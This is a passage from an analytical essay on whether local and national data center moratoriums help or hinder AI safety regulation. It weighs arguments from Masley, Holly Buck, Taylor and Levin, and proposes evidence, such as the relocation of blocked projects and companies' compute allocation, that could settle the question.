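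So far, Sanders, the best-known supporter of a national halt, has not behaved as Masley fears. He went on to propose a ban on superintelligence, and the Moratorium Act would keep the halt in place until other laws required federal approval of AI products before release. The risk is greater with governors and county officials, who can block a data center but have little power over AI models. After a popular halt, they have less reason to ask Congress for anything more.

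The LessWrong post is more concerned with party politics. It predicts that opponents will present the Sanders bill as proof that AI regulation is left-wing environmentalism in disguise, and will use the same accusation against later proposals to control computing. Purser shares the concern but thinks the bill might also prompt Republicans to develop their own position. Events in 2026 slightly support this second possibility. Abbott and Ayotte both supported pauses, and Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) quotes The New York Times calling opposition to data centers perhaps "the most bipartisan issue since beer." But Republicans who oppose a data center in their county may still oppose a federal AI regulator.

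A reader of Asterisk defended the Sanders bill as a way to build a coalition. The reader argued that people who come to it because of electricity costs or jobs also learn about the larger dangers of AI, and may listen because the bill takes their concerns seriously.

Masley would welcome those people but not every argument that brought them there. AI safety advocates already ask the public to believe something extraordinary, and he thinks they can't risk being caught repeating false figures about water. He also says that people who believe a chatbot request is a terrible waste often conclude that AI is useless, and then have no reason to worry about what it might become. Masley says that no safety group he knows of promotes the false figures, so he is warning about what an alliance might do to the movement. A safety group could also support a halt without mentioning water.

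### Control or only a veto?

The left also disagrees about halting data center construction. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, the academic Holly Buck calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably concentrate wealth further, although its supporters want the opposite. One way it could do so is by making data centers scarce. The companies that already own them would face fewer new competitors and could charge more, and poorer customers would lose access first. Buck wants democratic institutions to oversee how AI develops and doesn't think halts will produce them.

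Taylor and Levin reply that Buck never explains how the public would get such oversight from companies whose executives can call the president. They think people who disagree about almost everything else learn to act together in the local campaigns. They also point out that Janet Mills suspended her Senate campaign days after vetoing Maine's moratorium, but they don't show that the veto was the reason.

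Buck seems right that a halt gives people only a veto, since a town can refuse a data center but can't decide what models running elsewhere are allowed to do. Taylor and Levin have the better answer on tactics, because companies rarely give up power unless someone can penalize them for keeping it. Whether the veto leads to control depends on what campaigners ask for when a company or legislature offers a deal. Residents could settle for lower electricity bills and a new park, which would be a sensible bargain for them but would do nothing about AI safety.

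### Facts that would decide it

Researchers could measure relocation directly by following every blocked project for several years and recording when and where the same company next added similar capacity. If most of that capacity opened within a few months, blocking local projects would hardly slow AI. If companies commonly lost a year or more, the campaign would be delaying AI more than Masley thinks.

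It would also help to know what a company cuts when it runs short of computing power. If a developer maintained its training and limited users' access instead, that would confirm Masley's fear. No company now publishes how it divides its computing power between training and serving users, but regulators could require each company to report it.

The political dispute will be harder to settle, but the Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide early evidence. Some of its members campaigned for data center halts. If they support rules on AI models more often than similar members who didn't campaign for halts, that would suggest that the push for halts leads to AI regulation rather than replacing it.
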